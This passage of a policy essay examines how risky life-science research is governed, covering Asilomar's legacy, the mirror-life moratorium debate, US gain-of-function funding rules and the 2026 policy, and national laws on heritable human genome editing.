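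Researchers also learned from routine work. Talbot writes that by 1983 they had produced millions of recombinant clones in thousands of laboratories without demonstrating any actual hazard. If a million of these had been independent trials of the same experiment, with no accidents, we could say with 95% confidence that the chance of harm per trial was below about 3 in a million. The real clones were less informative, because the guidelines kept the most worrying experiments out of the sample and containment might have hidden some of the danger in the rest. So it made sense to relax the rules in steps, so that each group of exempt experiments could provide evidence about the next.

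Some people thought NIH was moving too fast. One member of its advisory committee objected in December 1979 that weakened bacteria had survived in people in greater numbers than scientists had predicted. He also pointed out that nobody had tested whether the bacteria could pass their new genes to the most common microbes in the gut. Grace notes that the strains were less weakened than their designers believed. The feared organisms never appeared, so this mistake did no known harm.

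Grace doubts that anyone can tell whether the precautions would have worked against a real danger. If organisms escaped about once a month, a safeguard that halved the rate would halve the damage from a bug that causes stomach ache. If the organism would destroy civilisation as soon as it escaped, the same safeguard would only delay that by about a month.

### Who chose the question

Most scholars who criticise Asilomar object to what its organisers left out. *CRISPR Democracy*, by Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that scientists used self-regulation to decide which forms of control the public could consider. By narrowing the question to the risks they knew best, the scientists made everyone else defer to their understanding of the problem. People worried about designing children or about who would own the new organisms had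 no part in the discussion. The paper also rejects the assumption that geneticists may do whatever they like unless they endanger public health.

Hurlbut took the argument further in *Taking responsibility* (2025), an essay for the fiftieth anniversary. In a passage reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, he grants that self-regulation may win public acquiescence and protect scientists' autonomy for a while, but thinks it has created distrust in the end. The historian Sheldon Krimsky, whom Grace quotes, made the more practical complaint that the participants assessed the experiments they themselves wanted to do, and so overlooked commercial uses and misuse.

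Berg regarded the meeting as a success, writing in *Nature* in 2008 that it had allowed geneticists "to push research to its limits without endangering public health". He thought scientists had earned much trust by raising the alarm themselves and accepting strict rules, and would have lost it if outsiders had exposed the problem. He and Baltimore told Grace that the conference worked because it stuck to scientific questions, and that the same format would not suit a dispute like the one over stem cells. In saying so, they partly accepted the criticism, since it means Asilomar is a poor model wherever people disagree about more than safety.

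The Cambridge case partly tests both positions. A board of laypeople mastered the subject in a few months and reached almost the same answer as NIH, so the organisers had less to fear from the public than many of them supposed. But the city's ordinance also dealt only with safety. The wider questions remained unanswered even when ordinary citizens made the decision, perhaps because a city council has power over laboratories but very little over the future of human genetics.

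### Mirror life: the warning of December 2024

The legal scholar Hank Greely, in Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars*, defines an "Asilomar" as a process in which scientists call for a moratorium on their own research until a meeting can sort out the issues. Mirror life fits only the first half of this definition, because scientists have called for a halt and held several meetings, but none of the meetings was supposed to end the halt.

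Many of life's molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands, but living things almost always use only one. Natural amino acids are nearly all left-handed, and sugars right-handed. Chemists can already make mirror-image proteins and lengths of DNA. A mirror organism could not evolve from existing life, because every complex molecule would have to flip at once. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) estimates that the ability to make a mirror organism is at least a decade away. *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) suggests that a concerted effort costing $500 million to $1 billion might achieve it sooner.

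In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science*, together with a long technical report. Their case, as WHO and Cuéllar and colleagues describe it, runs roughly as follows:

1. The immune systems of people, animals and plants evolved to recognise natural bacteria, so they might fail to recognise mirror bacteria and leave their hosts open to lethal infections.
2. The viruses and predators that keep natural bacteria in check might not be able to attack mirror bacteria, which could then spread like an invasive species.
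3. Most existing antibiotics would not work on them. People might develop new drugs and vaccines for themselves, but probably not for every threatened plant and animal.
4. The main benefit of mirror bacteria would be to manufacture mirror molecules for medicine, and chemists can make those without them.

Conclusion: nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not pose extraordinary dangers.

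The first two steps are inferences from how natural organisms recognise one another. The scientists invited readers to send arguments and evidence they had not considered. In 2025 Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety examined the analysis independently and supported its main findings.

The terms of this halt are much stricter than those of 1974. Under the Berg letter, scientists could resume once they had either better evaluated the hazards or found a way to contain them. "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" (2024) accepts only evidence of safety as grounds for resuming, and it rules out even organisms with built-in biological containment, the solution that had made scientists at Asilomar optimistic. Grace's example of the monthly escapes helps explain why. If a single release could do irreversible harm around the world, containment that relies on a weakened strain has to work every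 time, and the recombinant strains turned out to be hardier than expected.

The argument depends heavily on the benefit being low. If WHO is right that mirror bacteria would do little beyond satisfying scientific curiosity and technical ambition, they come closer than any other major case to meeting Gardiner's condition for using maximin, that the gains from going ahead matter little.

### Support for a halt

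About 300 people from six continents returned to Asilomar in February 2025 to discuss the future of biotechnology, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. Cuéllar and colleagues report that hundreds of scientists, ethicists and policymakers supported governance and safeguards there and at a later meeting at the Institut Pasteur in Paris. Their position is weaker than the original call, because someone can favour governance without accepting a moratorium.

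International bodies have issued similar warnings. A summary of the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* recommends a global forum to agree on "red lines" well before anyone can make a mirror organism. The board worries that steady progress on components will make the final step cheaper and put it within reach of more people. WHO is following the science and offers governments its general framework for reviewing dangerous research. None of these statements binds laboratories, although a US funding prohibition now names mirror organisms.

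Cuéllar and colleagues want public and private funders to promise not to pay for attempts to make mirror bacteria. As many funders as possible would have to join, especially the largest, because researchers turned down by one could apply to another. An international code of conduct could follow, and eventually regulation of the key technologies. Funders would give up little by promising this now, because hardly anyone wants money for this work. Cuéllar and colleagues knew of nobody trying to create mirror bacteria in October 2025, and several scientists who once had that goal now oppose it. But four months later, WHO wrote that scientists had begun early work towards mirror bacteria. The two statements may differ only over whether work on components counts as trying to create the bacteria, and the same question underlies the main dispute about a moratorium.

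### Where to stop

The narrowest rule would forbid only making the finished mirror cell. Researchers could still make mirror molecules and almost everything else, but the rule would take effect when the remaining step was easiest, and a single laboratory could then defeat the halt.

Some scientists would stop earlier, at a mirror ribosome. Ribosomes build a cell's proteins, so a mirror ribosome could build mirror proteins, including some of those a mirror cell would need. In *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the National Academies' record of a September 2025 workshop, Andrew Ellington suggested that a mirror ribosome might be a red line because it could open a viable route to a system that copies itself. Joel Schneider and others asked how easily research would lead from one to the other, since major technical hurdles might remain. James Smith, of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, wanted unambiguous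 milestones at which researchers would stop while others assessed the evidence. The fund exists to support discussion of mirror life's risks, and it had asked the National Academies to hold the workshop. Its advisers include 11 of the *Science* article's authors.

An early line is harder to justify than a ban on the cell because the potential benefit is larger and the harm less direct. Suppose, in the units of the earlier decision table, that a mirror cell would have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe worth −1000. Suppose also that allowing mirror ribosomes adds 10 percentage points to the chance that someone goes on to build a cell. The expected loss from allowing them is

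0.05 × 0.10 × 1000 = 5,

so the committee should forbid them only if their benefits are worth less than 5. If allowing them adds 50 percentage points instead, the figure rises to 25. People who agree entirely about how dangerous a mirror cell would be can therefore still disagree about mirror ribosomes, because they differ about how many would-be builders the remaining hurdles and a ban on the cell would stop.

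The benefits are uncertain as well. Mirror molecules resist the enzymes that break down ordinary drugs, so they might last longer in the body, and researchers also hope to use them in diagnostics and data storage. WHO thinks chemical synthesis could meet the medical demand, in which case forbidding mirror ribosomes would sacrifice little. But if synthesis remains slow or expensive for large proteins, the ban would delay useful drugs. Cuéllar and colleagues believe governments can prevent mirror bacteria without unduly hindering work on mirror molecules, but they accept that the red lines are not yet clear. Scientists met in Manchester in September 2025 to discuss where to draw them.

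Cuéllar and colleagues also warn that some scientists may want to protect their own research. Pollack's confession about rationalising applies here too, and it is a reason to let people outside the field help decide where to set the limit.

### Doubts about the danger

Several speakers at the National Academies workshop thought the evidence was too thin for firm conclusions. Karl Thompson said that views differed on the threat from mirror cells in natural environments and that many ecological questions were open. Nicholas Adams thought natural barriers might limit progress towards a self-replicating mirror organism. Others pointed out that some right-handed amino acids occur in nature, so living things already have some exposure to mirror molecules. Romy Chakraborty thought it was too early to settle on measures to reduce the risk. Philip Dawson stressed that mirror molecules offer significant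 opportunities and few dangers. The National Academies endorsed none of these individual opinions.

The doubts about survival deserve weight, because a mirror bacterium would do little damage if it starved outside the laboratory, where most food has the wrong handedness. But Douglas Cameron noted at the same workshop that cells able to live on molecules without any handedness might be dangerous if they escaped. A sceptic would therefore have to show that every feasible design would fail, because one that might survive is enough to justify a halt. That burden is uneven, but a halt gives up almost nothing as long as the finished cell promises so little. The sceptics' objections count for more against restrictions on components, where useful work is at stake.

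Researchers could resolve some of this uncertainty without making an organism. Participants proposed studying how immune systems respond to mirror molecules that the field agrees are safe to test, and James Wagstaff called for a research agenda to narrow the gap between the experts' estimates. Worrying results would strengthen the case for stopping well before anyone makes a cell. Reassuring results would address only the first step of the argument, because they would not show how a whole cell would behave in soil or seawater. The 2024 warning does not specify which findings would meet its standard of "compelling evidence" of safety.

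## Funding prohibitions: gain-of-function research

Cuéllar and colleagues wanted research funders to promise not to pay for mirror bacteria. In July 2026 the US government adopted such a rule, in a footnote to a policy aimed mainly at gain-of-function research that makes viruses and other agents more dangerous. American officials have restricted that research since 2014, almost entirely by refusing to pay for it.

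A funding agency can act quickly and without new criminal law, because it already chooses which projects to support and can write conditions into its grants. But a scientist it turns down can look for another sponsor. The virologist Ron Fouchier disclosed in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015) that both the European Union and NIH funded his work in Rotterdam, so an American refusal could reduce his laboratory's funding without closing it.

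### The pauses of 2012 and 2014

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), the term "gain of function" entered policy debates in 2011 because of two NIH-funded projects on H5N1 avian influenza. Critics feared that an altered virus might escape or that someone might misuse the published results. Influenza researchers voluntarily paused such work in 2012 and resumed it in 2013. In October 2014, after unrelated safety lapses in government laboratories, the White House paused new federal funding.

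The funding pause covered projects that officials could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses cause worse disease in mammals or spread more easily between them through the air. Surveillance, vaccine development and most testing of natural viruses could continue. Officials asked scientists with existing grants or other sponsors to stop such work voluntarily. NIH's infectious-disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects that might fall under the pause, but the Congressional Research Service could not determine which projects were paused.

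The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy, after an advisory board and the National Academy of Sciences had considered the risks and benefits. It could therefore end without anyone showing that the research was safe.

### Two estimates of the same danger

Two American public-health researchers, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause and tried to put a number on the danger. American laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four levels, had reported 4 accidental infections. The records covered 2,044 laboratory-years, so the rate was about 0.2% per laboratory per year. Simple models put the chance that one infected worker would start a global outbreak at 5% to 60%. Multiplying the two gives

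0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001 and 0.002 × 0.6 = 0.0012,

which they rounded to a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year.

Past influenza pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population. If between 1% and 60% of those people died, Lipsitch and Inglesby calculated, each laboratory-year would carry an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths. (They give 2 million as the lowest toll for an actual pandemic, but their inputs produce about 17 million, and only a figure near that size fits the expected 2,000.)

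Fouchier replied that in his own laboratory an infection that then spread to others would happen far less often than once in 33 billion years. He called this risk negligible. His upper figure is about 40 million times smaller than theirs, and the gap comes from these assumptions:

| What Fouchier assumed | Divides the risk by about | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Only infections with viruses count | 4 | None of the reported infections involved a virus; he used "less than one" |
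| Ten people have access, against an average of 34 | 3.4 | The size of his facility |
| Airtight cabinets, protective equipment, training and work in pairs prevent infections | 10 | His own assumption |
| Staff have had a matching vaccine | 3 | 65% efficacy in studies of healthy adults |
| Staff take an antiviral drug after any possible exposure | 5 | Reported efficacy of about 80% |
| A vaccinated and treated worker gives off less virus | 100 | His own assumption, drawing on earlier studies |
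| Quarantine cuts a worker's contacts from about 100 to one at most | 100 | Hospital policy |
| The laboratory strains spread less well than pandemic influenza | 2 | Results in ferrets |

Much of the disagreement is about which laboratories to count. Lipsitch and Inglesby used the record of American laboratories in general, whereas Fouchier described a single facility with unusually strong protection. He recommended restarting the research only in laboratories with comparable safeguards. A funder who accepted his entire calculation would still need a separate one for each laboratory without those safeguards.

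His use of the infection record is weaker than it looks. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) pointed out in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* that zero observed infections are compatible with any rate up to about 3 divided by the number of laboratory-years. Here that is 3/2,044, or 0.15%, hardly below the 0.2% they started with. They added that accidental infections had occurred in laboratories in China, Singapore, Britain, Russia and Taiwan, and that laboratories commonly fail to report them.

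Fouchier also multiplied his safeguards' failure probabilities together as if each safeguard would fail independently. But a worker who doesn't notice an exposure won't take the drug or go into quarantine. Fouchier thought that electronic monitoring made this unlikely. If it happened in one exposure in a hundred, his estimate would be about six times higher with his other numbers unchanged, which is still a tiny risk. The chance that the whole analysis is wrong matters far more, as it did for the particle collider. If there is one chance in a thousand that his safeguards achieve almost nothing and the true risk is 1 in 10,000 a year, the overall risk is about 1 in 10 million a year, more than 3,000 times his upper figure.

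The higher estimate has problems too. It leaves out vaccines, drugs and quarantine, which would reduce the harm at least somewhat. The 60% death rate comes from recorded human cases of H5N1, and people with mild infections often never see a doctor, so the true rate may be lower. Fouchier noted that no ferret had died after catching the virus through the air, and he doubted that a strain adapted to ferrets would spread as well among people. Lipsitch and Inglesby had already listed several of these reasons why their figures might be too high, along with reasons why they might be too low, including weaker safety standards in other countries.

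The historical evidence is inconclusive. Fouchier could cite a decade of transmission studies without a recorded infection. Others had suggested that the Russian influenza epidemic of 1977 began with a laboratory accident. He replied that nobody knew what had happened, and that influenza researchers at the time worked with limited containment and tested strains on people.

Both sides estimated the risk, but their estimates differed so much that it remained unquantifiable for a funder's purposes. Even with the worst death toll in the exchange, 1.4 billion, Fouchier's upper figure implies about 0.04 expected deaths per laboratory-year, while the lowest figure from Lipsitch and Inglesby is 2,000. A project certain to save ten lives a year would save far more people than it killed on his estimate and far fewer on theirs, and a funder would have no justification for choosing a figure midway between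 them.

Fouchier also disagreed with Lipsitch and Inglesby about the benefits. He thought the work would help people to understand and eventually prevent pandemics. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that a funder should compare it with other uses of the same money, such as surveillance or safer influenza research. They noted that nobody had ever identified a pandemic strain before its pandemic, and said they could see no effect of the H5N1 experiments on governments' preparations. They also argued that surprise discoveries are a reason to fund science but not to favour its most dangerous branch, since safer experiments produce surprises too. This seems their strongest argument because it doesn't depend on the disputed death toll, though it requires a safer project that could answer a similar question.

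### From review to prohibition

In January 2017 the White House described the kind of review that would allow agencies to fund this research again. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, adopted such a review that December, and the pause ended. Officials would examine proposals likely to create, transfer or use enhanced pathogens with pandemic potential. HHS was the only agency to set up such a review, and the only one that has since reported funding such work.

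Whether a funding restriction applied depended on how the research was classified, which was disputed for a project at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH had funded researchers there who modified a bat coronavirus, and both the original and the modified virus could infect human cells. Critics thought that the 2014 pause should have stopped the project and that HHS should later have reviewed it. Defenders replied that the modification had not made the virus more transmissible. NIH both funded the research and decided whether the restrictions covered it, and it reportedly concluded that neither the pause nor the 2017 framework applied.

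In May 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published a policy to replace the 2017 framework and two older policies on research that could be misused. COGR, an association of research universities, complained that the new policy vastly expanded the number of agents and types of experiment that needed review and placed heavy new burdens on institutions. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and told OSTP to revise or replace the policy within 120 days.

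OSTP took more than 14 months. In the meantime, NIH identified projects to suspend or terminate, and the Department of Agriculture stopped accepting applications for such work after 20 June 2025. In July 2025, the Congressional Research Service reported that it was unclear whether the older policies still governed research that the 2024 policy would have covered.

### The policy of July 2026

The replacement is the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July. It forbids federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" at home or abroad. To fall under that heading, research must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes:

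- making a biological agent more harmful;
- disrupting useful immunity to it, or the effect of a vaccine;
- making it resist useful drugs or other measures, or evade detection;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- creating or restoring an eradicated or extinct agent.

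The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The examples include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and trade losses in an important farm product. This test matters because harmless work can produce some of the seven outcomes. Fouchier notes that virologists made the vaccine for measles, mumps and rubella by adapting the viruses to grow in various cells, which weakened them in people. Such adaptation changes what a virus can infect, but nobody would expect it to cause a health crisis.

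The executive order's definition, as the University of Georgia reproduces it, covered work that would "seek or achieve" an outcome. The 2026 policy adds "substantial risk", so it also covers scientists who are trying to do something else.

A second category, potential dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that "could potentially result" in one of the outcomes and have such consequences. Agencies may fund it after a review. For an outcome to count as potential, experts must expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The review has several stages:

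1. The lead scientist judges whether the proposal meets either definition and confirms the answer in writing.
2. If it might, the scientist and an institutional review entity, a panel of at least five qualified people without conflicts of interest, analyse the risks and benefits before applying.
3. If an agency is considering the project, they write a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risk.
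4. A single independent third-party review body, serving all federal agencies, makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days. It can take 30 days or less in a declared emergency or for national security.
5. Once the project has money, the institution checks it at least once a year.

The risk plan must include changes to the experiments that keep the project out of the prohibited category. Reviewers cannot use the plan to license prohibited work. However, a footnote tells readers to weigh the value of medical countermeasures against the possible harm when they apply the definition. Some research might therefore fall outside the prohibition because of its benefits, although the policy's opening paragraph says there should be no such research "in any circumstance".

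If a funded project may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the lead scientist must stop work at once and notify the institution and the agency within 24 hours. The review body may audit up to 25% of each year's negative attestations, the written statements that a project is not covered. A random audit would therefore miss, on average, at least three-quarters of any mistaken ones, though agencies must check the attestations on all proposals they are considering for funding.

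A scientist or institution that violates the rule can lose its current funding and its eligibility for federal life-science money for up to five years. The penalties can follow a failure to recognise and report an unexpected result, as well as deliberate lies. Institutions must certify that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay. Mondaq's legal analysis *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* warns that this exposes them to the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money obtained by false statements. These sanctions make the rule binding, which the 2012 pause was not. They may also lead cautious universities to avoid permitted work that resembles prohibited research.

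The policy also stops federal funding for life-science research involving countries or entities of concern, whatever the experiment. Federal agencies have to judge whether safety oversight in other countries meets American standards before they fund risky work there.

### What a refusal to pay cannot reach

The U.S. Government concedes in a footnote that only further legislation could stop all such research by American institutions. A company with no federal money can continue the research, though officials "strongly" encourage it to adopt similar oversight and warn that not doing so may count against it if it later seeks federal funds. A university that takes federal life-science money must also monitor its privately funded projects and report each year any that meet the policy's definitions. These may include experiments that the policy gives the government no power to forbid.

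The policy also does not restrict most purely computational research. Scientists may use federal money to build models or design new biological agents on a computer, unless the work involves an entity of concern. The restrictions apply once a proposal includes plans to make the designed agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that OSTP will convene a group to monitor work that combines biology and artificial intelligence, but has not called for a ban on using AI in hazardous projects. Because of this exemption and the gap for private money, one team could design an agent with a federal grant and another could build it with private funds without either team breaking the funding rule.

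Officials have not quantified "substantial risk" or "non-trivial likelihood", and "significant negative societal consequences" covers everything from epidemics to lost trade. Fouchier and Lipsitch could honestly apply these terms to the same experiment and put it in different categories. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt a transparent framework with objective criteria. That would make review panels more consistent, but they would still lack evidence about how often the feared outcomes occur.

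The definition is vague, but because it is based on outcomes, it can cover organisms that don't yet exist. Earlier rules relied mainly on lists of known pathogens, which are easy to apply but miss anything new. A footnote to the first outcome names the creation of mirror organisms but doesn't mention mirror ribosomes or other components, so the dispute about where to stop remains unresolved.

### Supporters and critics

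In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH director Bhattacharya (2026) called the policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research and said that such work could significantly endanger American lives. ASPR, the HHS preparedness office, presents the policy in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* as a single clear standard that replaces several complex and subjective ones, and expects the independent reviews to restore public trust. A single standard is an improvement after the confusion of 2025, but it is harder to accept that the standard is clear while so much depends on undefined degrees of likelihood.

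Microbiologists mostly object to the breadth of the categories. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) said that shutting down research in these categories would impede the response to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead. Infectious-disease and biosafety experts in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) had similar worries about preparedness. Virologists who defend the research argue that viruses will mutate anyway, so scientists should anticipate the changes and prepare vaccines rather than wait. HHS replies that the policy does not forbid essential medical products or countermeasures. This only partly answers the critics, because scientists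 often can't tell in advance which basic studies will lead to a countermeasure.

Others think the policy is too weak. In a New York Times essay quoted in The Defender's *New York Times Publishes Op-Ed Calling for Stronger Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research*, the molecular biologist Alina Chan calls for a binding standard that covers private laboratories. She wants an independent regulator to enforce it, rather than the scientists and their funders. The 2026 review body would only partly satisfy her. Its members must have no conflicts of interest, but the funding agencies set it up and receive its recommendations, and it has no authority over private laboratories.

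### What had taken effect by December 2026

Agencies had until 18 October 2026 to create the review body. Their guidance was due by 17 November under one section of the policy, but another section allows 180 days, which would run to 16 January 2027. Research institutions also have until 16 January to set up their panels and start annual training.

Under NIH's notice of 28 July, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects the agency had already identified as potentially dangerous stay paused until it sets its own requirements. The suspension ends once agencies have issued guidance and the review body exists. Researchers can then send potential cases for review, but the prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research has no planned end. OSTP must review the policy at least every four years.

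On 17 November, the law firm Jones Day (2026) published a summary of the new rules that mentioned no agency guidance and no working review body. Searches up to December found no announcement of either, and no list of entities of concern, though agencies may have made progress without publicising it. NIH (2026) published a draft biosafety policy in August to replace the guidelines that grew out of Asilomar, but that is a separate proposal. Unless agencies have lifted the suspension without announcing it, scientists whose projects NIH paused in mid-2025 have been waiting for about 18 months, and how long they wait depends on when officials finish the procedures, regardless of what anyone learns about the danger.

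## Criminal law and licensing: heritable genome editing

A privately funded laboratory can ignore American funding rules, but it must obey criminal statutes and licensing laws. Many governments use such laws to stop doctors from starting pregnancies with edited embryos. The only scientist known to have started such pregnancies, He Jiankui, did so in China in 2018, when the Chinese rule against it carried no penalty of its own. China and Japan have since passed criminal laws against this, while several American companies have begun working on embryo editing.

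### What laboratories can measure

CRISPR is a tool that finds a chosen stretch of DNA and changes it. If a clinic injected it into an egg along with the sperm, it could in theory correct a disease in every cell of the future child. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* explains that this would include the cells that become eggs or sperm, so later generations could be free of the disease too, but they could also inherit any mistakes.

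Researchers first need to know how often the editing tool makes unintended changes, which could disrupt healthy genes. Newer versions are more accurate. In June 2026, a team at Columbia University used one of them, base editing, on early human embryos with notable precision, according to TecnoAndroid's *Editing genetico degli embrioni, Cathy Tie*.

The tool may also miss some of an embryo's cells, leaving a mixture that biologists call a mosaic. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) describes a meeting in Pretoria in October 2026 where two South African scientists, Michèle Ramsay and Janine Scholefield, explained this problem. If the unedited cells grow into the liver, an edit meant to prevent liver disease may not work. A clinic can remove and test a few cells, but testing all of them would destroy the embryo.

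Suppose that one cell in ten is unedited and the clinic tests five. The chance that all five look correct is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59,

so the test would miss the problem more often than it found it. The clinic would need to test 29 cells to bring the chance of a miss below 5%.

Laboratory work can reduce this uncertainty but not remove it. Researchers can edit embryos that nobody will transfer to a womb, take them apart and count those with faults. If they found no faults in 300 embryos, they could say with 95% confidence that the method fails in fewer than about 1 embryo in 100. They could not certify the particular embryo a couple hoped to use, but the couple would know the odds, as patients do with most treatments.

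### What only births could reveal

Many genes have more than one function. He Jiankui altered the gene CCR5 to make children resistant to HIV, and The Hastings Center's *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing* mentions that the edited gene may have unknown effects in the brain. Researchers can learn something about such effects from animals and from people who naturally carry unusual versions of a gene. It therefore seems less worrying to change a disease-causing gene back to the version most people have than to give a child a rare version. But neither kind of study would show how a person edited as an embryo will be at 40.

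Some harm might not appear in the edited child. An accidental break in one copy of a gene often has no effect if the other copy works, but it could lead to disease generations later, in a descendant who inherits a broken copy from each parent.

The International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT) wants long-term safety data from several generations of monkeys or other primates before anyone considers human use. ISCT concedes in *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* that researchers would still be unsure how far the results applied to people. Hank Greely makes a similar point about new treatments in general. TecnoAndroid reports him as saying that volunteers died in some first human trials even though earlier work had given no warning.

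Evidence from births would also accumulate slowly. By the same arithmetic, doctors would need to follow about 300 edited children and find no serious harm in any of them to show that editing seriously harms fewer than 1 in 100. Greely thinks editing would help very few people, since most couples can already have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. The uses that are easiest to defend, for couples with no other way to have a healthy child of their own, would therefore take longest to produce this evidence.

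Some objections to heritable genome editing do not depend on evidence about safety. van Beers (2020) writes in *Rewriting the human genome, rewriting human rights law* that most legal systems prohibit or severely restrict changes to the human germline, meaning eggs, sperm and embryos. A recurring reason is that such changes would conflict with dignity, justice and equality. Others object that an embryo cannot consent, that only the rich might be able to pay, or that parents would begin to choose children's traits. A good enough safety record would give a legislature a reason to lift its prohibition if it worried only about safety, but not if it thought parents had no right to choose their descendants' genes.

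### Four ways to make a prohibition binding

The oldest binding international rule is Article 13 of the Council of Europe's 1997 Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine, known as the Oviedo Convention. Its opening, quoted in *Human Germline Interventions* (Hildt, 2016), allows changes to the human genome only for preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic purposes. The article also forbids any intervention that aims to change the genome of descendants. It makes no exception for safety or disease prevention, so a doctor in a country that has ratified the convention could not defend such a change by proving that it was safe and would prevent a disease.

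Britain relies on licensing. Under the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, a public authority, the HFEA, decides who may do research on human embryos. Foong explains in *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing*, a summary of a talk Greely gave in May 2025, that the HFEA has licensed gene editing on embryos in their first 14 days. Scientists must then destroy the embryos and may not transfer them to a woman. The Act does not mention gene editing, but it covers the technique because it regulates work on embryos, whatever the tool. The authority also learns through licensing who is doing the work before anything goes wrong, whereas prosecutors usually become involved afterwards.

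In the United States, Congress restricts heritable genome editing through the federal budget. A rider, which is a condition attached to a spending law, stops the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering any trial that would involve embryos with heritable changes. Nobody can lawfully run such a trial without the FDA's permission, so the rider binds even companies that have never taken public money. It therefore reaches much further than the funding prohibition on gain-of-function research.

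The rider bars the FDA from considering an application, however good the evidence, so a company with years of reassuring results would have to persuade Congress before the agency could judge those results. The rider also lapses with the spending law that contains it unless Congress renews it, which may be why some writers call the American rule a moratorium and others a ban. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (September 2026) reported that the rider was still in place.

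A separate rider, the Dickey-Wicker Amendment, forbids federal spending on research that creates or destroys human embryos. It leaves laboratory editing lawful in most states for scientists with private or state funding (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025, *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*).

China now uses criminal law, and Japan will soon do so with a stated maximum sentence.

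| Country | Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo | Editing embryos in a laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Prohibited | Allowed under licence, for up to 14 days |
| United States | No lawful route, since the FDA may not consider an application | Allowed in most states, but not with federal money |
| China | A crime since March 2021 | Allowed, with ethical review |
| Japan | Prohibited, with up to 10 years in prison from July 2027 | Allowed after notice to the government |

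### How many countries prohibit it

Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues surveyed 106 countries in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (2020) and found relevant policy documents in 96. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, by one of the survey's authors, reports that 75 countries prohibited heritable editing, five of them with possible exceptions, and that none explicitly permitted it. In the other 31, the survey found neither a prohibition nor explicit permission.

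Countries are much less united about laboratory research on embryos that nobody will use to start a pregnancy. Dalhousie University (2020) reports the survey's counts:

| Policy on laboratory research | Countries |
|---|---|
| Permit it | 11 |
| Prohibit it (four with exceptions) | 23 |
| Indeterminate | 6 |
| No policy | 56 |

The figure of 75 is evidence against the claim that embryo editing is unregulated, but it probably overstates how many countries could punish someone for it, because Baylis and colleagues counted guidelines and codes as well as statutes. Darnovsky, Hasson and Krahn (2021), three of the survey's authors, explain in *Response to Levrier re* that they classified countries by reading the texts and did not try to predict how courts would apply them.

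*Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* reports an earlier survey of 39 countries, in which 25 banned heritable genome editing through legislation. Another four banned it through guidelines, which are easier to change and harder to enforce. These were India, Ireland, Japan and China, where He Jiankui did his experiment.

### The He Jiankui case

In 2003 two Chinese ministries issued ethical guidelines on embryonic stem-cell research. Zou and colleagues write that He Jiankui plainly violated them by using edited embryos to start pregnancies, but the guidelines specified no charge or sentence for doing so. Officials could often do little more than criticise or warn people who broke rules like these.

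China also required ethical review of research on people. Measures issued in 2016 required medical and research institutions to set up their own ethics committees. Members often held other posts at the same institution and had no relevant training. National and regional committees gave only advice, and nobody clearly supervised the local ones. The institutional committee was therefore the only check that He's project had to pass, although foreign and Chinese scientists had widely agreed that such work was premature. Zou and colleagues report that this committee did not comply with the regulations.

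He Jiankui edited embryos for a couple in which the father had HIV. In November 2018, just before an international summit on genome editing in Hong Kong, he announced that twin girls had been born. The statement from the previous summit, in 2015, had not stopped him, although the Chinese Academy of Sciences had helped to organise that meeting.

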